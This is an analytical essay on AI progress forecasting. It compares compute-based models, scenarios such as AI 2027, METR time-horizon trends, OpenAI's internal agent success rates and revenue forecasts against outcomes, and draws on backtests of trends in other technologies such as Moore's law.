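### What happens if compute slows

Cotra treated algorithms and compute as separate sources of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. The paper uses this dependence to predict METR's time horizons.

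1. The horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, so $Y=F(AC)$ for some function $F$.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments that use compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ reflects how much additional experiments help. If $E$ grows exponentially, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$.

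3. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at constant rates. If the two kinds of compute keep the same proportions, one growth rate is then a fixed multiple of the other:

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt}=c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute along nearly straight lines with similar slopes. It showed signs of levelling off among the largest models, but these signs weakened after the researchers corrected for how each developer had divided its compute between model size and data.

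They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this path, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

The slowdown is too far off to test, but one of the premises has already failed, because the horizon's growth rate has not stayed constant. Its doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. At OpenAI, horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so under this formula research and training compute would have to grow about tenfold each year to sustain the new pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic.

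Two omissions may explain the failure. The compute series excludes inference, which reasoning models use much more heavily. The main model also assumes that only compute limits research, so more labour, including labour supplied by AI, can't speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone. In an appendix they add a term for labour, which allows the horizon to grow faster without additional compute.

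The forecast date of 2033 for one-month (167-hour) tasks now looks much too late. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, and doubling about every two and a half years would be enough to reach 167 hours by 2033. The proportional rule could still be useful with a new constant. Under that rule, if compute growth halved today, the doubling time would return to roughly its old seven months.

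### A scenario from 2021

Neither model describes what developers will do next. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and continued year by year up to 2026.

The scenario's predictions about methods held up best. In it, companies turn their models into chatbots in 2022. In 2024 some systems write notes to themselves as they work, but they easily go off track and often end in gibberish. By 2025 developers care less about model size and more about making models "run longer" before they answer, using systems of several cooperating parts that Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. Developers train these systems by reinforcement learning to act as agents, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

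This prediction, made three years before o1-preview, was close to what happened. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), Kokotajlo said that he had asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He was wrong about the training material. In the scenario, models become agents by playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and later video games, but developers actually trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process video games, or how little revenue this would bring.

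Kokotajlo took his growth rates largely from Cotra, but expected costs to fall about 50% faster than she did and spending to grow somewhat less. He expected algorithms to improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, while the later estimate implies a 243-fold gain. His figure for the largest training run of 2024, $5\times10^{25}$ operations, was still close. Because his estimate for algorithms was low, his predictions of capability would be expected to be too low as well, and many were. In the scenario's version of 2025, AI can produce particularly helpful new ideas only by luck, whereas by the end of 2026 AI had solved two Millennium problems.

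*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine correct for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some claims were as vague as "the hype is building". The evaluation found that technical predictions were generally more accurate than social ones, and that predictions about capabilities tended to be too cautious.

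The social predictions went wrong in ways that better technical knowledge would not have fixed. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into territories, each with its own censorship and software. Neither developed as he described, though he told Collier that the effect of propaganda is hard to measure and could be larger than it appears. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American controls on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as in the scenario. His claim that AI would not visibly accelerate economic growth was more cautious, and he now thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use chatbots.

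### Counting orders of magnitude in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he forecast progress by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute. He expected training compute and algorithms to contribute half an order of magnitude each per year. Together they would give a tenfold increase a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth in the later comparison with Cotra's model. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts his total at roughly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027, which he thought would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

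He had an easier task than Cotra, since researchers had measured more of the trends by 2024. But he also added a category that her model lacked, "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His past examples were training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and software that lets a model use tools. He expected further gains from letting models think for much longer, perhaps for millions of tokens, and from turning chatbots into agents that could do the work of a remote employee.

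Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview. The forecast had described the mechanism correctly, and more specifically than Kokotajlo's. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because a recent OpenAI employee may have known what the company was working on. The forecast also gave no growth rate for unhobbling. Almost any improvement that didn't come from more compute or more efficient training could count as unhobbling, so a prediction that it would occur could hardly be wrong. The category was still useful because it gave readers a reason to expect gains beyond the measured trends, though no estimate of their size.

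The main prediction about pace cannot be judged yet. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and there is a year left.

His claims about industry and politics have a mixed record. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) lists trillion-dollar computing clusters and an inevitable arms race between the United States and China among the essay's main themes. Investment has grown faster than he projected. He also expected openly available models to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese developers have released open models only months behind the best closed ones. The rise in effective compute did not indicate whether companies could keep their lead.

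### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Reasoning models were already on sale when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so it tests how forecasters adjusted to the new method, not whether they foresaw it. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027, speeds up AI research and leads to superintelligence by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They calculated a pace for each measurable quantity, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it took twice as long. The overall figure of about 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but they considered that method worse. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate by the main method had risen to about 75%.

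The predictions behind the total varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Predictions about total compute were mostly on pace. The largest single training run may have been behind, since Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. Their descriptions of 2025 were more accurate. As they predicted, personal assistants attracted few users, while more specialised agents began to change programming.

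The scenario's underlying model forecast METR's 80% time horizon well, but the curve published with the scenario was much too fast. Actual horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, and at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The chart that readers saw contained an error, and its curve rose faster than a typical run of the model.

The overall grade implies later dates for the scenario's events. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than these because they thought growth in compute and in the number of researchers would slow.

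The scenario was also faster than its writers expected. According to Wiblin, they thought at publication that a superhuman programmer would arrive about a year and a half later than in the story, which has it arriving in early 2027. Counting from April 2025, that delay implies about 55% of the scenario's pace. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace was therefore slower than *AI 2027* but faster than its writers expected.

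In February 2026, AI's contribution to research was one of the scenario's predictions furthest behind schedule. By November it was five months ahead, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario's central mechanism has started to work at one company, and the grade for 2025 was a poor guide to the following year.

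The predictions about China fared worse. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo finds the same gap between technical and political predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and argues that extrapolating trends works for technical progress but helps little in predicting political decisions.

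### Timelines that moved back and forth

o1 and o3 led many people to expect human-level AI sooner, and timelines shortened in early 2025. They lengthened again later that year. At the start of 2025, the Metaculus forecast for strong general AI was July 2031. By January 2026 it was November 2033.

Wiblin gives several reasons for the reversal besides the cost of longer thinking and more reinforcement learning. Many people in the industry had hoped reasoning training would carry over to almost everything users asked for, as instruction tuning had. But models that became much better at mathematics and programming did not suddenly become good at booking flights or organising events. A second reason is that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so some of AI's help only keeps progress from slowing. The *AI 2027* team had left this out of its first model, and including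 it made the team's forecast dates one to two years later.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member of the team with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. On November 10, everyone on the team forecast that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

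METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason. The factor of 1.7 is METR's estimate of a doubled pace, divided by 1.2, the pace that would remain without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the probability of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%.

The team made new forecasts in several ways. It got dates in July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run. Extrapolating from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The team also kept its old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. The median of those that remained was February 2027.

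That last method needs particular caution. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures contain it, and those futures have unusual settings. The result then depends on the least supported part of the model. Those settings may be correct, but the model may also be missing something. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong, and said their analysis was hurried.

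The new dates also depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated, AI's contribution would be a factor of between about 1.2 and 2.1.

A shift of a few years does not by itself show that a forecast was bad. If a milestone is ten doublings away, it is almost six years off with a doubling time of seven months and a little over three years off with a doubling time of four months. A forecaster who changes their mind about which rate will last must therefore move the date by two and a half years, about as far as the Metaculus forecast moved during 2025. A median can shift this much and stay well inside the forecaster's range of plausible dates.

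The reasons for the swings are more informative. Timelines lengthened in 2025 although the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at their new, faster rate. People had good arguments that longer thinking and reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive, and inferred that overall progress would slow. They could not estimate what developers would find next, or how much AI would help. The November 2026 update has a similar weakness in the other direction, because it assumes that an acceleration seen at one company will continue. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, that would count against the update.

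## AI in use: where benchmark forecasts and practice part

A forecaster who had predicted METR's time horizon exactly would still have overestimated how much work people can hand over to AI. By November 2026 the best public models could complete about half of the METR test tasks that take a person 27 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them. On the most comparable figures, practice was about a year behind the benchmark. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, by contrast, were too low, with actual revenue up to twice as high.

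Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score, and these tasks also suit reinforcement learning best. A forecast can therefore remain accurate for benchmarks after reasoning models arrive but fail for work in which success is harder to define. Progress on WeirdML V2, whose setting developers had not focused on, showed no speed-up.

### What OpenAI's agents complete unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents complete the research tasks people give them without anyone stepping in.

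| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9× |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6× |

Coding agents' success varied a lot by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded in 79% of cases between August and mid-October when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring. At the rate in the table's first row, closing that gap would take about 16 months.

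Automatic checking doesn't explain this contrast well. A program can test whether code for running models works and how fast it is, so reinforcement learning should suit it. These tasks may be longer or depend on more of the company's other software. A forecast based only on which tasks a program can check would probably have ranked these two in the wrong order.

OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each of these tasks succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times people. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report published on September 6, describes this method. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for November and warned that researchers may have changed what they hand over. Success rates can rise without a better model if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, and the figures understate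 the improvement if they have started to hand over harder jobs of the same length.

The September report also announced that OpenAI had met the target it set in autumn 2025 of having an "automated research intern" within a year. The company defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition included no success rate. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A forecast about AI doing this kind of work needs to specify a success rate and how much human help is allowed, just as a benchmark forecast needs to specify a compute budget.

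### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's November report, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared time horizons as follows.

1. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the time horizons they would be expected to have on METR's tasks at 80% success.
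2. He estimated the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time. Google's data came from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.
3. He divided the converted horizon by the horizon inside each company.

For matching models, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times the internal ones. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

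He attributes the gap to how people build benchmarks. A designer who needs a program to mark each attempt as a success or failure will choose tidy tasks and leave out much of what makes real work difficult. He credits METR with understanding this problem and trying to fix it.

### How much of the gap is real

The largest ratios depend on a conversion that gives much longer horizons than METR's own tests. METR's 27 hours at 50% success implies around 5 hours at 80%, given the usual fivefold gap between the two, while Naam's figure for the best model is 26.7 hours. Small errors in the index also matter, because under Ho and colleagues' published conversion each ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, and placing a model five points too high more than doubles its horizon. The ratios for *AI 2027* have a separate problem if Naam used the curve published with the scenario, because that curve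 rose too fast even for METR's tasks.

The choice of 80% success matters too. OpenAI's agents fell just short of 80% even at monitoring training runs. A 50% horizon is easier to estimate because the October success rates, 46% and 35%, are close to 50%. If each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours at OpenAI. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, but 16 minutes is well below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data.

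| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | Horizon at OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, best model, 80% success | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Naam, matching models, 80% success | about 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| METR's tests, 80% success | about 5 hours | 12 to 16 minutes | 19 to 25 |
| METR's tests, 50% success | 27 hours | about 2.2 hours | 12 |

The 6.6 hours assumes that Naam used the same 12-minute estimate in both of his comparisons.

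Some assignments at a company are impossible for an agent, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or because the request makes no sense. Naam's critics raised this objection, and it affects the two thresholds very differently. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible and the agent completes the others with probability $p(t)$, then

$$\text{measured success}=(1-q)\,p(t)$$

If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the $\beta$ of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by a factor of five, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

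The human times may not be comparable either. The people METR timed were new to the code, and in METR's own software work, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, work estimated at 2.2 hours could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole gap at 50% success. It would explain none of the gap if OpenAI's estimates also assume a newcomer.

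OpenAI's figures also follow a stricter rule about help, counting an attempt as a failure if a researcher steps in to change the goal. Nobody can step in during METR's tests. A ratio of hours exaggerates the difference in difficulty when one of the horizons is short. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder between 2 and 30 minutes. Naam's figure of 12 minutes falls in that range, so the first 2.5-fold increase, to 30 minutes, would take little extra ability.

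Follow-up work by METR also supports Naam. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Some of the gap must therefore be real, though 133 is far too high an estimate. A ratio of 12 is more defensible, but even that could mostly reflect different ways of estimating human time.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. A factor of 12 is about 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at METR's latest rate, so someone using the benchmark trend to predict when AI would work unaided at OpenAI would have been about a year too early. Naam's factors of 33 and 133 correspond to errors of a year and a half and just over two years.

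The lag may be growing, as he argues. The March success rates give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, which is 2.6 times the horizon seven months earlier and implies a doubling time of about five months. METR's horizons grew almost fourfold in the same period. The calculated horizon at 80% success barely grew, from 13 to 16 minutes, because OpenAI's agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. If both trends continue at 50% success, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the horizon in practice will roughly double each year. But the five-month doubling time comes from two dates and a changing mix of tasks, so it is weak evidence for a long forecast.

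### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which leaves out much of the work they keep for themselves. Kinniment and colleagues tested some abilities that such work requires, and models did much worse than they did at programming. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

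These tasks are harder to train for because a program that recognises a useful test or a good philosophical argument is harder to write than one that checks a sum. Choosing a research direction is harder still, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

Models are still improving at these tasks. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". This improvement is hard to chart because the two ratings show the direction of the change but not its size, and they depend on what METR's staff consider useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

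The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a similar mix among OpenAI's staff. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

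Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat the low results as a permanent limit. But they have no measured rate of improvement to extrapolate, and they can't use the doubling time for programming tasks instead.

### Revenue was higher than forecast

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's tasks fits this description, but revenue does not.

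Respondents to the AI Digest survey of winter 2024–25 forecast most benchmark results well, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

An outdated starting figure explains about half of this error. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Confusion between annualised revenue and the total for the year probably mattered less. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full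 year, though the other 22 were vague.

At that growth rate revenue doubled about every five months, so the forecast was almost twofold too low but only about five months late.

Revenue forecasts for 2026 were again too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so its capability forecast was too fast even though its revenue forecast was too low. A slower, more accurate capability forecast would have made the revenue forecast worse.

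Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion. He thinks this may be too high, and it is the only forecast he lists that might be.

An agent that often fails can still be worth paying for. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, describing it and checking the result takes half an hour, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. Handing over the task saves an average of 53 minutes, even if every failed attempt is worthless. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its agents for three months. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even when agents' unaided success rate is low. The benefit depends on how quickly a person can check the work, which neither METR's horizon nor OpenAI's success rate measures.

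### Which outcomes need data of their own

The same AI Digest respondents, who forecast benchmarks well, overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some had predicted a surge of concern over jobs and safety. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Many had thought that models could not meaningfully help people with only basic training.

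Forecasts of AI use have also been too low, though by less. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds they were right. Capability rose quickly over the same period, so a forecaster who expected the economy to keep pace with benchmark scores would have been badly wrong.

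Extrapolating recent revenue growth gave a better forecast than assuming that growth would slow. Another 4.8-fold rise from the $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 would bring revenue to about $75 billion in July 2026 and about $145 billion at the end of the year. The July figure is still below the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic reached without xAI, but the superforecasters' $90 billion for December implied only a threefold rise over the year. As with time horizons, forecasters wrongly expected growth to return to a slower rate than the latest data showed.

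A capability trend predicts results on tasks like those it was fitted to. It can also give a rough date for when AI will work unaided in the same field, if the forecaster allows for a lag of about a year and revises it as companies publish more data. The relationship between benchmark results and practice will differ between companies, partly because they measure different things. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if Claude does most of the work under human supervision, so this figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

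An experiment can measure the benefit directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The models came out four months apart, and on trend the time horizon would slightly more than double over that period. A computer could score the task, so the speed-up may be smaller in research where people must also decide what is worth doing.

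## Other technologies: why a trend can outlast the methods behind it

AI's trend lines cover less than eight years and only a few changes of training method. Other technologies have longer records, and many of them kept improving at a fairly steady rate while engineers replaced one method with another. AI got about a year ahead of its old trend, which is a fairly ordinary forecasting error by the standards of those technologies. Their records are weaker evidence that any particular trend will continue, because researchers have mostly studied technologies that kept improving.

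### Stacked S-curves

A single method usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears some limit. The logistic function describes this S-shaped path:

$$f(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-r(t-\tau)}}$$

$L$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the speed, and $\tau$ is the midpoint, when the method has reached half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data contain very little information about the ceiling.

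A trend keeps rising if a second method with a higher ceiling takes off as the first levels off. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 article, explains Moore's law this way. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, even though no single manufacturing technique lasted that long.

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021), Burg and Ausubel looked for the separate curves in data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They counted transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, because chips had also been getting bigger. A sum of six logistic curves fitted the data better than exponential growth with one change of rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for three years or more.

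| Midpoint of wave | Ceiling (transistors per square millimetre) |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 |
| 1972 | 350 |
| 1980 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 8 to 10 million |

On average, a new wave came every 8.4 years and raised the ceiling about 14-fold. Together these two numbers determine the long-run doubling time:

$$8.4\text{ years}\times\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 14}\approx 2.2\text{ years}$$

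The long-run trend therefore continues only if new methods keep arriving about as often as before and each brings a similar improvement. If the wait between them doubles, the growth rate halves.

Moore's law did not keep to one rate. Burg and Ausubel fitted exponentials to the same data and found that density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. Extending the earlier rate for ten years from 1973 would have given a forecast about 11 times too high. AI's trend also changed slope after a few years, but it became steeper.

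The techniques behind the waves are easier to name in hindsight. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the last wave to deep-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with laser light. Researchers had demonstrated it in 1982, and manufacturers adopted it in the 1990s. As with reasoning models, the underlying methods were public for years before they changed the trend. The exact number of waves is also uncertain, because the six curves have 18 parameters in total, fitted to at most 55 annual values.

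### What backtests on other technologies found

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each year in a technology's cost record, they fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

The two best-known formulas are a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed his law for aircraft in 1936. It gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind.

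The two did almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then

$$\text{cost}\propto x^{-w}\propto e^{-wgt}$$

Wright's law then becomes Moore's law with an annual rate of $wg$. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20% and production doubles every three years, both laws predict a 20% fall in cost every three years. Their predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes, which it rarely did in these records. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

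AI forecasters have the same problem. Compute, spending and capability have all grown exponentially, so it's hard to tell from past data how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

A third formula, by the economist William Nordhaus, combined the effects of time and production. It matched past costs well but made such large and inconsistent errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

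### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random surprise with standard deviation $K$. Each surprise has a lasting effect, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. So the forecaster starts at the latest value and adds the average past change for each year ahead, without expecting the technology to return to an old trend line.

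For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on the last $m$ yearly changes, the typical error (the root mean square) is

$$\text{typical error}=\hat K\sqrt{\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\frac{m-1}{m-3}}$$

$\hat K$ is the estimate of $K$ from the same record, and the error is in logarithms. The term $\tau$ comes from the surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from estimating the average change from a short record, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the record. The last fraction accounts for error in estimating $K$ and is large only for short records.

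As an illustration, suppose a time horizon has doubled every seven months on average, the record contains six yearly changes, and $\hat K$ is 0.6. For a forecast two years ahead, the typical error is

$$0.6\times\sqrt{\left(2+\frac{4}{6}\right)\frac{5}{3}}\approx1.26$$

Since $e^{1.26}\approx3.5$, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. That is 1.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress. A longer record helps most with distant forecasts:

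| Years ahead | Typical error factor, 6 yearly changes | Typical error factor, 12 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

Extending METR's old doubling time from February 2025 gave a horizon about four times too short after 21 months. In this example, that error is only slightly larger than typical, but this conclusion depends on $\hat K$. Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, and two curves that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship give $\hat K$ values of 0.57 and 0.92 for something that doubles every seven months. However, no technology in their data improved that fast, including DNA sequencing. METR's measurements stayed close to a straight line until 2025, which suggests a lower value. If $\hat K$ were 0.3, the error would be more than twice the typical size.

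Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than its simple version predicts because one year of fast progress tends to follow another. Allowing for this would widen the two-year factor in the example from 3.5 to roughly 4.5.

Several of the records contain sudden changes of trend, and the tests include the errors these caused. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is the best evidence that a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing which method comes next.

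Two of their findings fit AI less well. Their forecasts became more accurate when based on more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested, but AI forecasters since 2024 would have done better using only the latest two or three years. Over long periods, the technologies they studied also tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted, whereas AI improved faster than predicted.

Farmer and Lafond's sample also favours extrapolation. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out.

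### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to superconductors. It measured the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the jump was 95 years, because 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate.

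Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth a century or more of progress that clearly broke from the earlier pattern. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy for a given weight. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is a rough upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends were smooth. Chess programs were never ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet was less than ten years ahead in image recognition.

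But a ten-year threshold is not very informative for a field that moves as fast as AI. At the old seven-month doubling time, ten years of progress would lengthen the time horizon more than 100,000-fold, so even an extraordinary advance would not count as a jump.

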